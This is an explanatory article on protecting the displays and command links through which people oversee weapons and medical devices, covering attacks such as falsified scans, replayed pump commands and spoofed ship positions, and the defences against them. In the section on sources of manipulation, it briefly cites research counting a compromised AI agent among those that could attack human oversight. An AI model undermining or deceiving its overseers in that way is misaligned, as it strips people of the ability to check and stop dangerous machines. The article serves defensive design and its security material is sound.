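# Securing human oversight interfaces in weapon systems and medical devices against manipulation

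## What an oversight interface is and how it can be manipulated

An oversight interface is the set of displays, alarms, controls and communication links through which a person supervises and directs a machine. Examples include a drone operator's ground station and the front panel of a hospital infusion pump, along with any network link over which staff program the pump. The ergonomics standard ISO 9241-110 similarly defines a user interface as all the parts of an interactive system that give users the information and controls they need for a task. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) notes that an interface lets a weapon's operator watch how the system behaves and switch it off or take over when it misbehaves. The operator loses both abilities if someone has changed what the screen shows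 or what the controls do.

A wrong action by a weapon system or medical device can kill someone, and a person at an interface is often the last check before that action happens.

### From sensor to physical effect

For example, an operator on the ground may have to approve a strike by an armed drone. The drone's camera and positioning receiver collect data (sensing). Software turns the data into a picture with a map position, a box around a vehicle and the label "hostile" (display). The operator considers the picture, her orders and whatever else she knows, and decides whether to approve the strike (judgement). If she approves, she presses a control, and a radio link carries her approval to the drone (command). The drone then releases its weapon (physical effect).

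An infusion pump is a bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. A nurse who sets one goes through the same five steps. The pump measures the pressure in the tube and checks for air bubbles, while the patient's weight and prescription come from hospital records. The screen shows the drug, its concentration and the dose. The nurse compares these with the prescription and the patient, enters a rate and confirms it. The pump's controller then passes the setting to a motor, which delivers the drug.

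Someone could interfere at any of the five steps, and the result differs from step to step.

| Step | What a manipulation changes in the engagement | What a manipulation changes in the infusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A decoy or a false position signal enters the data, and sound software draws a faithful picture of the wrong thing | A false weight or pressure reading enters the pump, which then calculates correctly from it |
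| Display | The sensor data are right, but the screen shows a wrong label, an old image or no warning | The screen shows a dose other than the one the patient is getting |
| Judgement | The facts on the screen are right, but their order, emphasis or timing pushes the operator towards approval | A run of false alarms leads the nurse to silence the real one |
| Command | The drone receives a forged approval or an altered target, or never receives the order to abort | The controller receives a rate that the nurse did not enter |
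| Physical effect | The weapon fires without a valid order, or fails to obey one | The motor runs faster than its setting |

The information path is everything between the sensors and the operator's display, and the command path is everything between the operator's action and the part that carries it out. The operator sits between the two, so securing the command path alone is not enough to protect the system. An operator misled by false information sends a genuine order, which even a well-guarded command path will deliver intact.

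An attacker may need to change only one number, as an invented example for the pump shows. A doctor prescribes 4 milligrams of a drug an hour, and the bag holds 2 milligrams in each millilitre. The pump divides the dose by the concentration and runs at 2 millilitres an hour. If an attacker changes the stored concentration to 1 milligram per millilitre, the pump runs at 4 millilitres an hour and delivers 8 milligrams an hour, twice the prescription. The screen still shows a dose of 4 milligrams an hour. To catch the error, a nurse would have to notice the flow rate or compare the label on the bag with the concentration on the screen.

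The nurse can read the bag and look at the patient. The operator of a distant drone usually has much less to check against because, as Puscas points out, everything the operator senses of the machine comes through the interface. The operator also checks the physical effect afterwards through the sensors and screen, so someone who controls the display can hide a wrong effect as easily as cause one.

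### In the loop, on the loop, and which loop

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves the action, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay on command systems for very fast weapons, use the terms "management by consent" and "management by exception" for roughly the same distinction.

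Interference affects the two arrangements differently. An in-the-loop weapon stays idle if it loses contact with its operator, so the main danger is a forged approval, or a real one obtained by deceiving the operator. An on-the-loop weapon keeps operating unless its designers have made it stop when contact fails, so an attacker can take the human out of the decision just by blocking the operator's order to stop.

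Definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop" vary. Cowen and Williams say a person who can start or stop the automation is in the loop, while a person on the loop controls only planning. By the more common definition, a person who can only halt a running system is on the loop. A claim that a weapon has a human in the loop therefore means little unless the speaker's definition is known.

Agreed definitions still leave open which decision the loop contains. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card made in collaboration with Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and launches. The missile flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates the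 intercept. A human is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but not if it is the guidance of the missile onto its target.

The pump has the same ambiguity. The nurse is in the loop at the start, because the pump will not run until she confirms the settings. For the next six hours she is on the loop, since the pump runs unaided while she checks it occasionally and can stop it. Whether the pump has a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant, and the safeguards for starting an infusion do little to help her notice hours later that something has changed the rate.

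American policy mostly avoids the phrase "human in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the Pentagon last revised its rules, explained that, contrary to common belief, the rules did not require a human in the loop and the phrase appeared nowhere in Defense Department policy. The British card notes one exception, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promises a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. That wording is better than most because it specifies the decision and, with the word "informing", covers the information path as well as the command path.

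### The American weapon classes

The US Department of Defense instead sorts weapons by who selects the target. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, contains three definitions.

Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer itself during the final approach, as long as the operator chooses the target. The class includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in without further help. For these missiles, the department relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

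Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Israeli Harpy as arguably an early example. From the early 1990s, this drone could detect and attack enemy radars.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed. A weapon with an attentive supervisor and a working stop control therefore still counts as autonomous under US definitions. Just Security matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one, though the AMRAAM illustrates why this match is only rough.

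The word "intended" matters because the same machine can fall into either class, depending on its settings and the procedures its users follow. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", and Just Security reports that they can run a whole mission on their own. Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who must still make the final decision on each engagement. If a software setting enforces the need for human approval, anyone able to change that setting could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without touching the hardware.

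Just Security criticizes the department for not making clear how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. The glossary limits breadth more clearly than this criticism suggests, since it excludes a general class of targets and even a particular model of tank. Changes over time are harder to address. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to seek cover by the time the swarm arrives. The formation no longer exists in the form the commander saw when he approved the attack. No one has tampered with anything in this example, but an adversary could try to widen the gap between what the commander sees at approval and what the swarm encounters.

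These definitions may change. The White House has given the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and wants a review every year after that, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of a presidential memorandum.

### Secure, validated, tamper-resistant

An oversight interface has to meet three demands, and work on one does little for the others.

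An oversight interface is secure if outsiders cannot read, alter or block the exchange between the person and the machine. Encryption helps prevent reading, and proof of a message's origin helps prevent altering. Neither prevents blocking, since a jammer can drown out a radio signal it cannot decipher.

An interface is *validated* when someone has shown that it works with real users in real conditions. Engineers distinguish this from verification, which checks a system against its written specification. A pump can fully meet its specification and still confuse its users if the specification is poor. According to Puscas, an interface gives effective control only if it is highly usable and its operators are adequately trained.

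*Tamper-resistant* means that the design prevents physical or software alteration of the device, or at least detects it.

A pump could fully meet the first and third demands and still deliver ten times the intended flow. Suppose its network link rejects every message from an unknown source, its case is sealed, and it runs only software that the manufacturer has signed. But the screen shows the hourly rate and the total volume side by side, in digits of the same size, and a tired nurse types the volume, 50, into the field for the rate, which should have been 5. Nobody has intercepted or altered anything, so the security features let the wrong rate through to the motor, as designed. More encryption could not have prevented this, but trials with working nurses might have caught the fault in the screen's layout.

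An interface can also be secure against outsiders and validated, yet easy to tamper with. A drone control station might have a secure link and a screen that operators read without trouble in every trial, while a maintenance port lets anyone with a few minutes alone in the room replace the software that draws the picture. The station stays secure and validated only as long as nobody changes it after testing. The Pentagon directive reflects this distinction in a small way by listing anti-tamper mechanisms, cybersecurity and human-machine interfaces as separate things for designers to provide.

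### Accident and attack

The directive's definition of "failure" includes both accidents and attacks. It lists human error, malfunctions and coding mistakes alongside cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing (false signals that pass for real ones) and decoys. This grouping makes sense from the point of view of the people harmed, since a strike on the wrong vehicle is equally bad whatever caused it. But judging whether an interface is safe requires different evidence for accidents than for attacks.

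A hospital can estimate the risk from accidental faults by how often they occur. Suppose a pump's display shows a wrong dose in one infusion out of 10,000, and the alarm that should catch the error fails one time in 1,000. If the two faults are independent, they coincide once in 10 million infusions, and the hospital can decide whether to accept that risk. It can't multiply the rates this way when there is an attacker, because the faults are no longer independent. Someone who can falsify the display may well be able to silence the alarm too, and will do both together.

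The attacker also chooses when to act, and can pick the one night when the backup is away for repair or the minute when friendly troops cross the target area. Accidents are not spread evenly either, since tired staff make more mistakes, but they are not timed to do the most harm. A year of use without an accident is decent evidence that accidents are rare, but very weak evidence about an attacker who has not yet tried, or who has tried unnoticed and is waiting.

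The Department of Defense recognises part of this when it requires that weapons function as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Unlike a malfunction, an adaptive adversary changes method once a defence works. The directive also says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest level possible. That goal is sensible and measurable for malfunctions, but it is much less clear what level of successful attack would be acceptable, or how a tester would measure it. A rough estimate is possible because attackers have limited money, skill and access, but it has to account for the attacker as much as the device.

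### Where manipulation can come from

The most familiar source of manipulation is an outsider who has no legitimate access and works through a radio link, a network or the scene in front of the sensors. People who call for security have this kind of attacker in mind.

An insider, such as a technician with a service password or an operator with a valid login, can issue orders without having to break any encryption. These orders pass every check of origin because they come from an authorised account.

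A supplier, or someone who has infiltrated one, can alter a component or a software update before the hospital or army receives it. The buyer then tests, seals and guards a device that was already altered when it arrived. Tamper seals fitted at delivery can only show later tampering, so they don't reveal the alteration.

The last possible source is the supervised software itself. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argues that human oversight gives attackers a new target and so needs its own protection. It counts a compromised AI agent among the possible attackers. Software can also mislead an operator without being hostile or compromised. For example, a target-recognition program may display a confidence score that is too high, and an operator prone to automation bias, the tendency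 to trust a machine over one's own doubts, may accept it. In many systems, the supervised program also produces most of what the operator sees, so to check it she needs at least one source of information that the program cannot write to.

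## Keeping what the operator sees true

Each stage of the information path, from sensor to network to software to screen, needs its own protection, because a safeguard at one stage can't repair an error from an earlier one. For example, if a hospital scale is faulty, even a well-protected network will deliver the wrong weight.

A false display that looks normal is often more dangerous than a blank one. A nurse will check on a patient whose monitor goes dark, but a steady, healthy-looking heart rate gives her no reason to go. *Security Tenets for Life Critical Embedded Systems* (2015), which carries the name of the US cybersecurity agency CISA but comes from a working group of defence and information technology companies, also warns that a corrupted system that still seems to work can be deadlier than one whose failure people notice quickly. Designers therefore have to keep the display accurate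 and make sure that a false one doesn't look normal.

### What a signature proves about a sensor

Authentication proves that a message comes from the source it claims and that nobody has altered it. A common method is the digital signature. The sensor keeps a secret key in a protected chip. For each reading, it computes a short fingerprint of the data, uses the key to turn the fingerprint into a signature, and sends the signature with the reading. The display holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. If anyone changes a single digit on the way, the check fails. CISA's tenets call for devices to ignore any data that fail such a check.

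Images are safer if they are signed where they are captured, because a hospital server that signs them on arrival will also sign any that someone altered on the way. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes cameras that sign each picture inside protected hardware as part of taking it. The signature covers a fingerprint of the final pixels and a statement of which device produced them. The proposal is for ordinary cameras, but the same reasoning applies to a drone's camera or a hospital scanner.

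A valid signature shows which key signed a record and that nobody has changed the record since, but not that the record is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes this point about C2PA, an open standard for attaching signed records of origin to media files. For example, if a drone films a plywood tank and signs the video, the signature will be valid even though the tank is fake.

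Many signals that military operators rely on have no digital signature. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System, which does not verify who sent a message. In June 2021 the system showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa at night and sailing almost to the entrance of Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in Crimea. Webcams on the quay in Odesa showed both ships still at their moorings.

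Signed broadcasts would have made that forgery much harder, but the webcams exposed it without any cryptography because they measured the ships' position in a different way and sent the result by a different route. A second sensor of a different type is also the main defence against decoys, which no signature can detect. A plywood tank can look real on a daylight camera but gives off no engine heat, so an infrared camera may reveal it unless the adversary puts a heater inside.

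### Altered scans on a hospital network

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when someone alters a working scanner's images before a doctor sees them. They trained a program to add lung cancers to three-dimensional CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then each read 100 scans, 70 of them altered.

The radiologists read the first 80 scans without knowing that the study involved tampering. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with fake tumours and gave a clean result to 94% of those whose real tumours the program had erased. The researchers then explained the attack and gave them the other 20 scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with fake tumours and 87% of those with erased ones. The warning helped them with fake tumours but made little difference to erased ones, probably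 because an erased tumour leaves nothing to re-examine.

The paper also gives higher figures, including 70% and 90% for the trial with the warning. Judging by the arithmetic, these seem to count a cancer-screening program, which every altered scan fooled, as a fourth reader. The trial with the warning had only five scans with fake tumours, so 60% means nine wrong readings out of 15. These numbers are a poor guide to the exact error rate in a hospital, but good evidence that experts can't reliably spot a forgery by eye. Image-generating software has improved a great deal since 2019.

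In a covert test, the researchers also intercepted and changed scans on a working hospital's network, where the scans travelled unencrypted. When they asked about this, the supplier of the hospital's image archive, a company with more than 2,000 installations, replied that encrypting such traffic was "not common practice". Encryption would have blocked this attack but would not have protected scans in storage, so Mirsky and colleagues thought the best way to detect tampering was for the scanner to sign each scan with a signature that stays with the file. The standard format for medical images already had room for signatures, but the researchers had not seen an archive that used them. They also advised hospitals to confirm that the radiologist's viewing program checks the signature.

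Another option is a watermark, a faint signal hidden in the image. Tampering disturbs the signal, which can show where the image was changed. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used watermarks, and suspected this was because they add noise to images that doctors need to be exact. *VeriOrigin* (2026) addresses this problem by combining a watermark with a way to recover the original image without loss. The method is still fragile on some medical images. On one set of magnetic resonance images, it located the altered areas with an F1 score of 0.715, while a rival method reached 0.750. (A score of 1 would mean marking exactly the altered area.) These images are smooth, with little fine texture for the method to use.

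Signatures can also cover less of a file than users assume. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that C2PA allows an "exclusion range", a part of the file that someone can change without the check failing. In a medical scan, the signature should cover the patient's name and the date as well as the pixels, because a genuine scan filed under the wrong name can do as much harm as a forged one.

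### Where a reading comes from and how old it is

Labels can be wrong even without an attacker. In October 2024, Baxter began recalling 2,461 heart stress-testing systems because they could give different exam files the same supposedly unique identifier, according to RecallCheck's *Hillrom Welch Allyn Q-Stress Cardiac Stress Testing System; cardiac stress test*. An archive that tells exams apart by this identifier alone could mistake one patient's exam for another's. Labels without a signature are also easy to alter deliberately. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that anyone can edit the ordinary descriptive data in a photo file, whereas editing a signed record invalidates its signature.

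The operator also needs to know that each message is current and not an old one sent again, a property called freshness. A signature alone can't provide this. If someone records an hour of a patient's normal heartbeat and plays it back later, the display receives readings that the sensor did sign. To prevent this, the sensor should include a running number and the time in each signed message. The display can then reject any message whose number it has already seen or whose time is too far in the past.

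Ordinary faults can also leave operators looking at out-of-date information. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0920-2026* (2025) reproduces a notice about a central monitoring system, which lets hospital staff watch several patients from one place. On one type of computer, the screen could freeze or the sound could fail. A frozen screen shows values that were correct when they appeared, so nothing about them looks wrong. A ticking clock next to the values would reveal the freeze by stopping. Software that greys out old values might not reveal it, since the freeze could stop that software as well.

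How quickly a reading goes out of date depends on what it describes. A patient's weight may be accurate for days, but a heart rate is out of date within seconds. For a moving target, the operator can multiply the age of the reading by the target's possible speed to find how far it could have moved. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second could move 300 metres in 30 seconds. In Just Security's example of a drone swarm sent after tanks that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier, tanks moving at that speed could be 12 kilometres away. Instead of only labelling the sighting "20 minutes old", the screen can draw a circle with a 12-kilometre radius around the last known position, so that the commander doesn't have to work out the distance.

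Operators can form a false picture from correct data even when no one has tampered with the system. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's recordings showed an airliner climbing along its normal route and sending a civilian identification code, but some crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

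American military investigators traced part of the error to a genuine identification code that the crew attached to the wrong aircraft. An operator checking the plane's identity had left his equipment set to the area around its departure airport, and the equipment picked up a military code there, probably from another aircraft. The consoles also showed altitude only as a number, so the crew had to compare successive readings to tell whether the plane was climbing. The investigators gave great weight to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, so better displays might not have prevented the disaster. Signatures and encryption would not have prevented it either, because every signal was genuine. A line on the screen linking each code to the position it came from, with an arrow for climb or descent, would at least have shown the crew the contradiction.

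### The software that draws the picture

Signed readings are of little use if the software that checks and displays them is corrupt. The Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that shows patients' vital signs, had no protection against this. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reported that all three versions of the monitor's software that the agency examined could fetch files from a fixed internet address belonging to a university and run them. The software did not check who had made the files, and it overwrote existing ones without keeping a record, so a hospital could not know what software its monitors were running. The monitors also sent patient data to the same address, and a nurse looking at the screen would have seen no sign of any of this.

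The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued its own notice on the same day, *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025). It knew of no related incidents, injuries or deaths. But the security company Claroty had taken over one of these monitors in a 2022 demonstration and made it show false vital signs, as it recounts in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*.

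Claroty thinks the function is the result of careless design rather than a backdoor, and that the manufacturer was probably not trying to harvest patient data. The manufacturer lists the address in its manual and tells hospitals to assign it to their own monitoring server, and Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor. This explanation is plausible, but CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* lists a separate flaw that an attacker could exploit over a network without anyone touching the device. In both cases, the monitor did not check that new software came from the manufacturer.

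The repair took several attempts. In December 2024 Contec sent CISA a version that left the network connection off when the monitor started, but the function CISA had found switched it on again. The patch that the FDA announced in July 2025 removes networking altogether. This protects the display from outsiders, but it also removes the remote viewing that some hospitals had bought the monitor for, so staff can now read the vital signs only in the patient's room.

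A patch also has to reach the people who use the device. FDA's *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd* (2025), a warning letter sent after a June 2025 inspection of Contec's factory, says the company had not checked whether customers understood its recall instructions. The agency also began steps to stop all of the company's devices at the American border. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas Governor orders cybersecurity audit of Chinese medical devices* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the governor ordered a review of networked devices in state-owned medical facilities. Two months later Senator Tom Cotton (2026) wrote to the FDA about the monitor. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that he wants the agency to review devices it cleared before 2023.

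The screen also needs protection from other programs. A drone operator's computer may run maps, messages and video side by side, and any program that can draw over the whole screen can cover a warning or imitate an official label. A trusted path prevents this by linking the user to the protected part of the system in a way that other software cannot imitate or intercept. For example, designers can reserve a strip of the screen, or add a small separate display, that only the protected software can write to. That software uses it to show the source and age of the picture and whether its signature passed the check. A green tick inside the picture would not show that the picture is genuine, because whoever forged the picture could draw the tick too.

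### A second channel and what it shares with the first

All these safeguards can fail, so the operator needs a way to check the display that does not depend on the software being supervised. For the Contec monitor, both agencies told staff to look for differences between the vital signs on the screen and the patient's condition. A nurse can take the patient's pulse by hand, for example, and no one can alter that reading through the network.

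A device's own record is a much weaker check. EconoTimes' *FDA Lists Class I Recall for Luna G3 BPAP System Devices* (2026) describes a fault in 7,533 breathing-support machines that could leave clinicians with inaccurate records of therapy pressure. A clinician using the record to check whether the machine was working properly would have been relying on the faulty part.

The operator of a distant drone can't check her display against the scene in person, as a clinician can with a patient, so someone has to build her a second channel. This could be a ground observer or another aircraft whose video reaches her by a different radio link and appears on a screen that the first drone's software can't control. A second channel is expensive, and a hypothetical example shows how easily the money can be wasted.

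Suppose each of two channels has a 0.01 probability of giving a false picture because of its own faults. If the channels are independent, the probability that both are false is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Now suppose both run over one network, which an attacker controls with probability 0.005, and that such an attacker will falsify both. Both channels are then false either because the attacker controls the network (0.005) or because the attacker does not control it and both channels fail by themselves (0.995 × 0.0001). The total is about 0.0051, which is 51 times the figure for independent channels, and about 98% of it comes from the attacker controlling the network.

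The same calculation shows which improvements are worth paying for.

| Arrangement | Chance that every channel is false at once |
|---|---|
| Two independent channels | 0.0001 |
| Two channels on the shared network | 0.0051 |
| Three channels on the shared network | 0.0050 |
| Two channels on the shared network, each ten times more reliable | 0.0050 |
| Two channels on a shared network half as likely to be compromised | 0.0026 |

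Adding a third channel on the same network barely reduces the risk, and neither does using much better sensors. Making the network safer cuts the risk nearly in half, and moving one channel off it would cut the risk far more. The figure of 0.005 is a guess, as any probability of an attack must be, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value. The shared network accounts for most of the risk as long as it is much more likely to fail than both channels are to fail independently.

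The Contec monitors are a real example of a shared weakness. CISA warned that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at the same time, so comparing one of these monitors with another would not have given a hospital an independent check.

Buying from different manufacturers helps less than one might expect, because two brands can have the same flaw. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall EDAN* (2026) covers 195 central monitoring systems from another company, Edan, whose manual and factory settings wrongly contained public internet addresses. Edan told customers to make sure that their systems were not using the same address range as the Contec monitors. This makes Claroty's explanation more likely, since a bad example copied around an industry would produce this pattern. Before counting two channels as independent, a buyer should ask what they share, including power supply,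 clock, signing keys, software components and maintenance staff.

### Whether more checks overload the operator

Every extra channel, label and warning takes up some of the operator's attention. People who see too many warnings stop reacting to them, and missed alarms can be deadly. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-2151-2025* concerns a bedside oxygen monitor whose alarms people did not hear or recognise, with consequences including delayed treatment and respiratory failure. The manufacturer responded by drawing attention to instructions in the manual, including one not to silence the alarm or turn it down. Puscas warns that even dashboards meant to make a weapon's artificial intelligence easier to understand add complexity, which can weaken human control.

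If each of the two channels in the example is wrong in 1% of readings, independently of the other, they disagree in about 2% (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). That produces about 20 warnings per 1,000 readings, nearly all caused by harmless faults. With a third channel, some disagreement occurs in about 30 readings per 1,000. Asking people to be more suspicious also causes false alarms. When Mirsky and colleagues gave one of their radiologists ten scans with crudely pasted tumours and ten with real ones, the radiologist caught all ten fakes but also rejected three of the real scans, a rate of false alarms no hospital could work with.

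These are good reasons not to show the operator every check, but software can handle most checks without her. It can verify signatures, message numbers and times, and alert her only when a check fails. A third channel adds disagreements, but it also lets software identify which channel differs from the other two and report it to a technician. The operator should get a warning when the difference could change her decision. Heart rate readings of 71 and 0 justify a warning, but 71 and 73 don't. If two sensors disagree about whether a vehicle is military, the operator should be interrupted however busy she is.

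Filtering also has weaknesses. All the channels depend on the software that compares them, so it needs as much protection as the network in the example. An attacker who knows the threshold can also keep the false reading's deviation just below it. The threshold still limits how far he can distort the reading, which is useful for a heart rate but not for a target's position if a school is 50 metres away.

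Designers must also decide what the screen should do when a check fails. The working group's rule of ignoring unauthenticated data is too strict for some medical displays. A monitor that blanks a patient's heart rate because a security certificate has expired hides information that is probably correct. It can instead keep showing the value, clearly marked as unverified, and prompt the nurse to check the patient. The group warns that a system can be so secure that it becomes unsafe, for example if nobody can change its settings in an emergency without a password. If an attack can wait, the weapon should not accept approval until the picture passes the check. A ship's crew with a missile apparently coming towards them can't wait, and has only seconds to decide whether to act on a picture that may be false.

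## Making sure a command comes from the right person

After an operator with accurate information makes a decision, her order still has to reach the machine. The machine receives only a string of digits from a radio, a network cable or a keypad, so its designers must give it a way to check that the order came from her and isn't a copy of an old one.

### An authenticated command, step by step

Suppose a nurse at a ward's central station wants to change the rate of an infusion pump in a patient's room. A well-protected command goes through six steps.

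1. The station identifies the nurse. She taps a badge and types a PIN, so a thief would need both. The station also checks that her account has permission to change this pump, which engineers call authorisation.
2. The station shows her the exact action: the pump, the patient, the drug, its concentration, the old rate and the new one.
3. She approves, and the station ties her approval to that whole description instead of recording a bare "yes".
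4. The station adds a counter, which goes up by one with every command. It then computes an authentication tag, a short number that depends on every character of the message and on a secret key that the station and the pump share.
5. The pump computes the tag again with its own copy of the key. It changes the rate only if the two tags match and the counter is higher than the last one it accepted.
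6. The pump reports what it did, in a message with its own tag and counter, and the station shows the report to the nurse.

The last step is easy to do badly. If the pump just repeats "3 millilitres an hour" back to the station, the nurse learns only that her message arrived. A reading from a sensor on the motor would show her how fast the pump is actually running.

### What exactly the operator approved

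A system can accept a command its operator didn't intend even when all six steps go as planned. Suppose a malicious program on a drone operator's computer shows her one vehicle while preparing a command to strike another. She presses "approve", the computer adds a correct tag, and the drone accepts the command. The program didn't need to steal the key because it controlled both what she saw and what the computer tagged.

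A trusted path between the operator and the protected software closes this gap. For commands, it could be a small separate unit with its own screen, button and key. The operator's main computer sends a proposed strike to the unit, which displays it and computes the tag over exactly what its own screen shows. The malicious program can propose any target, but it can't obtain a valid tag for the second vehicle unless the unit displays that vehicle. The operator must also be able to recognise the target on the screen. Few people would notice one wrong digit in a long coordinate, so a small picture or a position on a map would be a better check.

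The approval has to cover everything that determines the physical effect. In the earlier example, where an attacker halves the concentration stored in a pump, an approval for "4 milligrams an hour" would still match the altered setting. If the nurse had instead approved "4 milligrams an hour at 2 milligrams per millilitre", the pump could detect the mismatch, stop and ask her to confirm again. This catches only changes made after she approves. If the wrong concentration is already on the screen when she confirms, she approves the error and the tag is valid.

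For a moving target, designers can tie an approval to one tracked object, a boundary and an expiry time, because an approval tied to fixed coordinates would be useless within seconds. For example, an approval might cover one vehicle inside a set circle for the next five minutes. If the vehicle leaves the circle or the sensor loses it, the weapon needs a new approval. If the time limit is short, a slow link can make a valid approval expire before it reaches the weapon.

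### How long the tag should be

An attacker without the key can still guess the tag. A tag of *t* bits has 2^*t* possible values, so one random guess succeeds with probability 2^-*t*, and an attacker who tries *N* different tags for the same message succeeds with probability *N* × 2^-*t*. At ten guesses a second, an attacker can make 864,000 guesses in a day.

| Tag length | Possible tags | Chance of success in one day |
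|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | Certain, in under two hours |
| 32 bits | About 4.3 billion | About 0.0002 |
| 64 bits | About 1.8 × 10^19 | About 5 × 10^-14 |

An attacker's chance of guessing a valid tag also depends on how fast the receiver checks messages. At 10,000 messages a second, the chance against a 32-bit tag would rise to about 20% a day.

*Block Cipher Modes*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, considers a 64-bit authentication tag long enough for most uses. It advises against shorter tags unless the system limits how many checks can fail before it retires the key. The tag then needs at least log2(failures allowed ÷ acceptable risk) bits. For example, 1,024 failures and a risk of one in a million require 30 bits. A later NIST draft, *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2024), sets a minimum of 32 bits for shortened tags.

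An adversary can exploit a strict limit by sending junk messages. At ten a second, 1,024 of them would use up the limit in under two minutes, and the operator's genuine orders would then fail unless a new key was ready. A longer tag allows a higher limit. In an example from the draft, a 64-bit tag with about 17 million permitted failures keeps the risk to 2^-40, roughly one in a trillion. At ten guesses a second, reaching that limit would take more than 19 days, leaving time to notice the attack.

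The limit on guesses has to cover all the devices that use the same key. If 500 pumps share a key, an attacker has 500 places to guess, and anyone who extracts the key from one stolen pump can command the other 499. Giving each pump its own key avoids both problems, but the hospital then has 500 keys to manage.

### Why a recorded command still passes

A longer tag does nothing against a replay, an old message sent again, because the recording already contains the right tag.

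This weakness affected a remote control that some people with diabetes used with Medtronic insulin pumps. The remote's signals lacked freshness, the assurance that a message is current. CISA's *Medtronic MiniMed MMT-500/MMT-503 Remote Controllers (Update A)* (2018) warned that someone could record the remote's radio signal and send it again to make the pump give another dose of insulin. The attack worked only if the patient had switched on two options that were off by default. The pump also gave a physical alert, and the patient could suspend the dose.

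Medtronic told users to disable the feature and return the remotes. According to the FDA, the company sent the 2018 notice only to people whose pumps were under warranty, and only in October 2021 extended it to everyone it thought might still have a remote. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that the American recall covered more than 31,000 remotes and that there was no known harm to patients.

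A counter would have stopped the replay. In the following example, the last command that a pump accepted was number 57.

| What arrives | Last number accepted | What the pump does |
|---|---|---|
| Command 58 with a valid tag | 57 | Delivers the dose |
| A recording of command 58 | 58 | Rejects it, because the number is not higher |
| The recording with its number changed to 59 | 58 | Rejects it, because the tag no longer matches |
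| Command 61 with a valid tag, after interference blocked 59 and 60 | 58 | Delivers the dose and records the gap |

The pump has to keep the last number stored even when someone changes its battery. If the counter restarts at zero, every old recording becomes valid again.

But a counter can't detect delay. If an attacker holds back command 62 and releases it an hour later, the pump will still accept it, as long as the last command it accepted was 61. To prevent this, the sender can add a timestamp, which requires both clocks to agree. Alternatively, the receiver can issue a nonce, a number used only once, and accept only a command that includes it and arrives within a few seconds. This requires a two-way link and an extra exchange of messages, which takes time. The delay is acceptable for most strike approvals, but an order to stop should not have to wait for it.

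### Pumps that Medtronic could not repair

Medtronic's pumps had a more basic flaw than its remotes. They exchanged radio messages with blood glucose meters and other accessories over a protocol that, according to CISA's *Medtronic MiniMed 508 and Paradigm Series Insulin Pumps*, did not properly implement authentication or authorisation. Someone nearby could change a pump's settings and control insulin delivery. FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) warned that an overdose could cause dangerously low blood sugar and stopping delivery could lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood.

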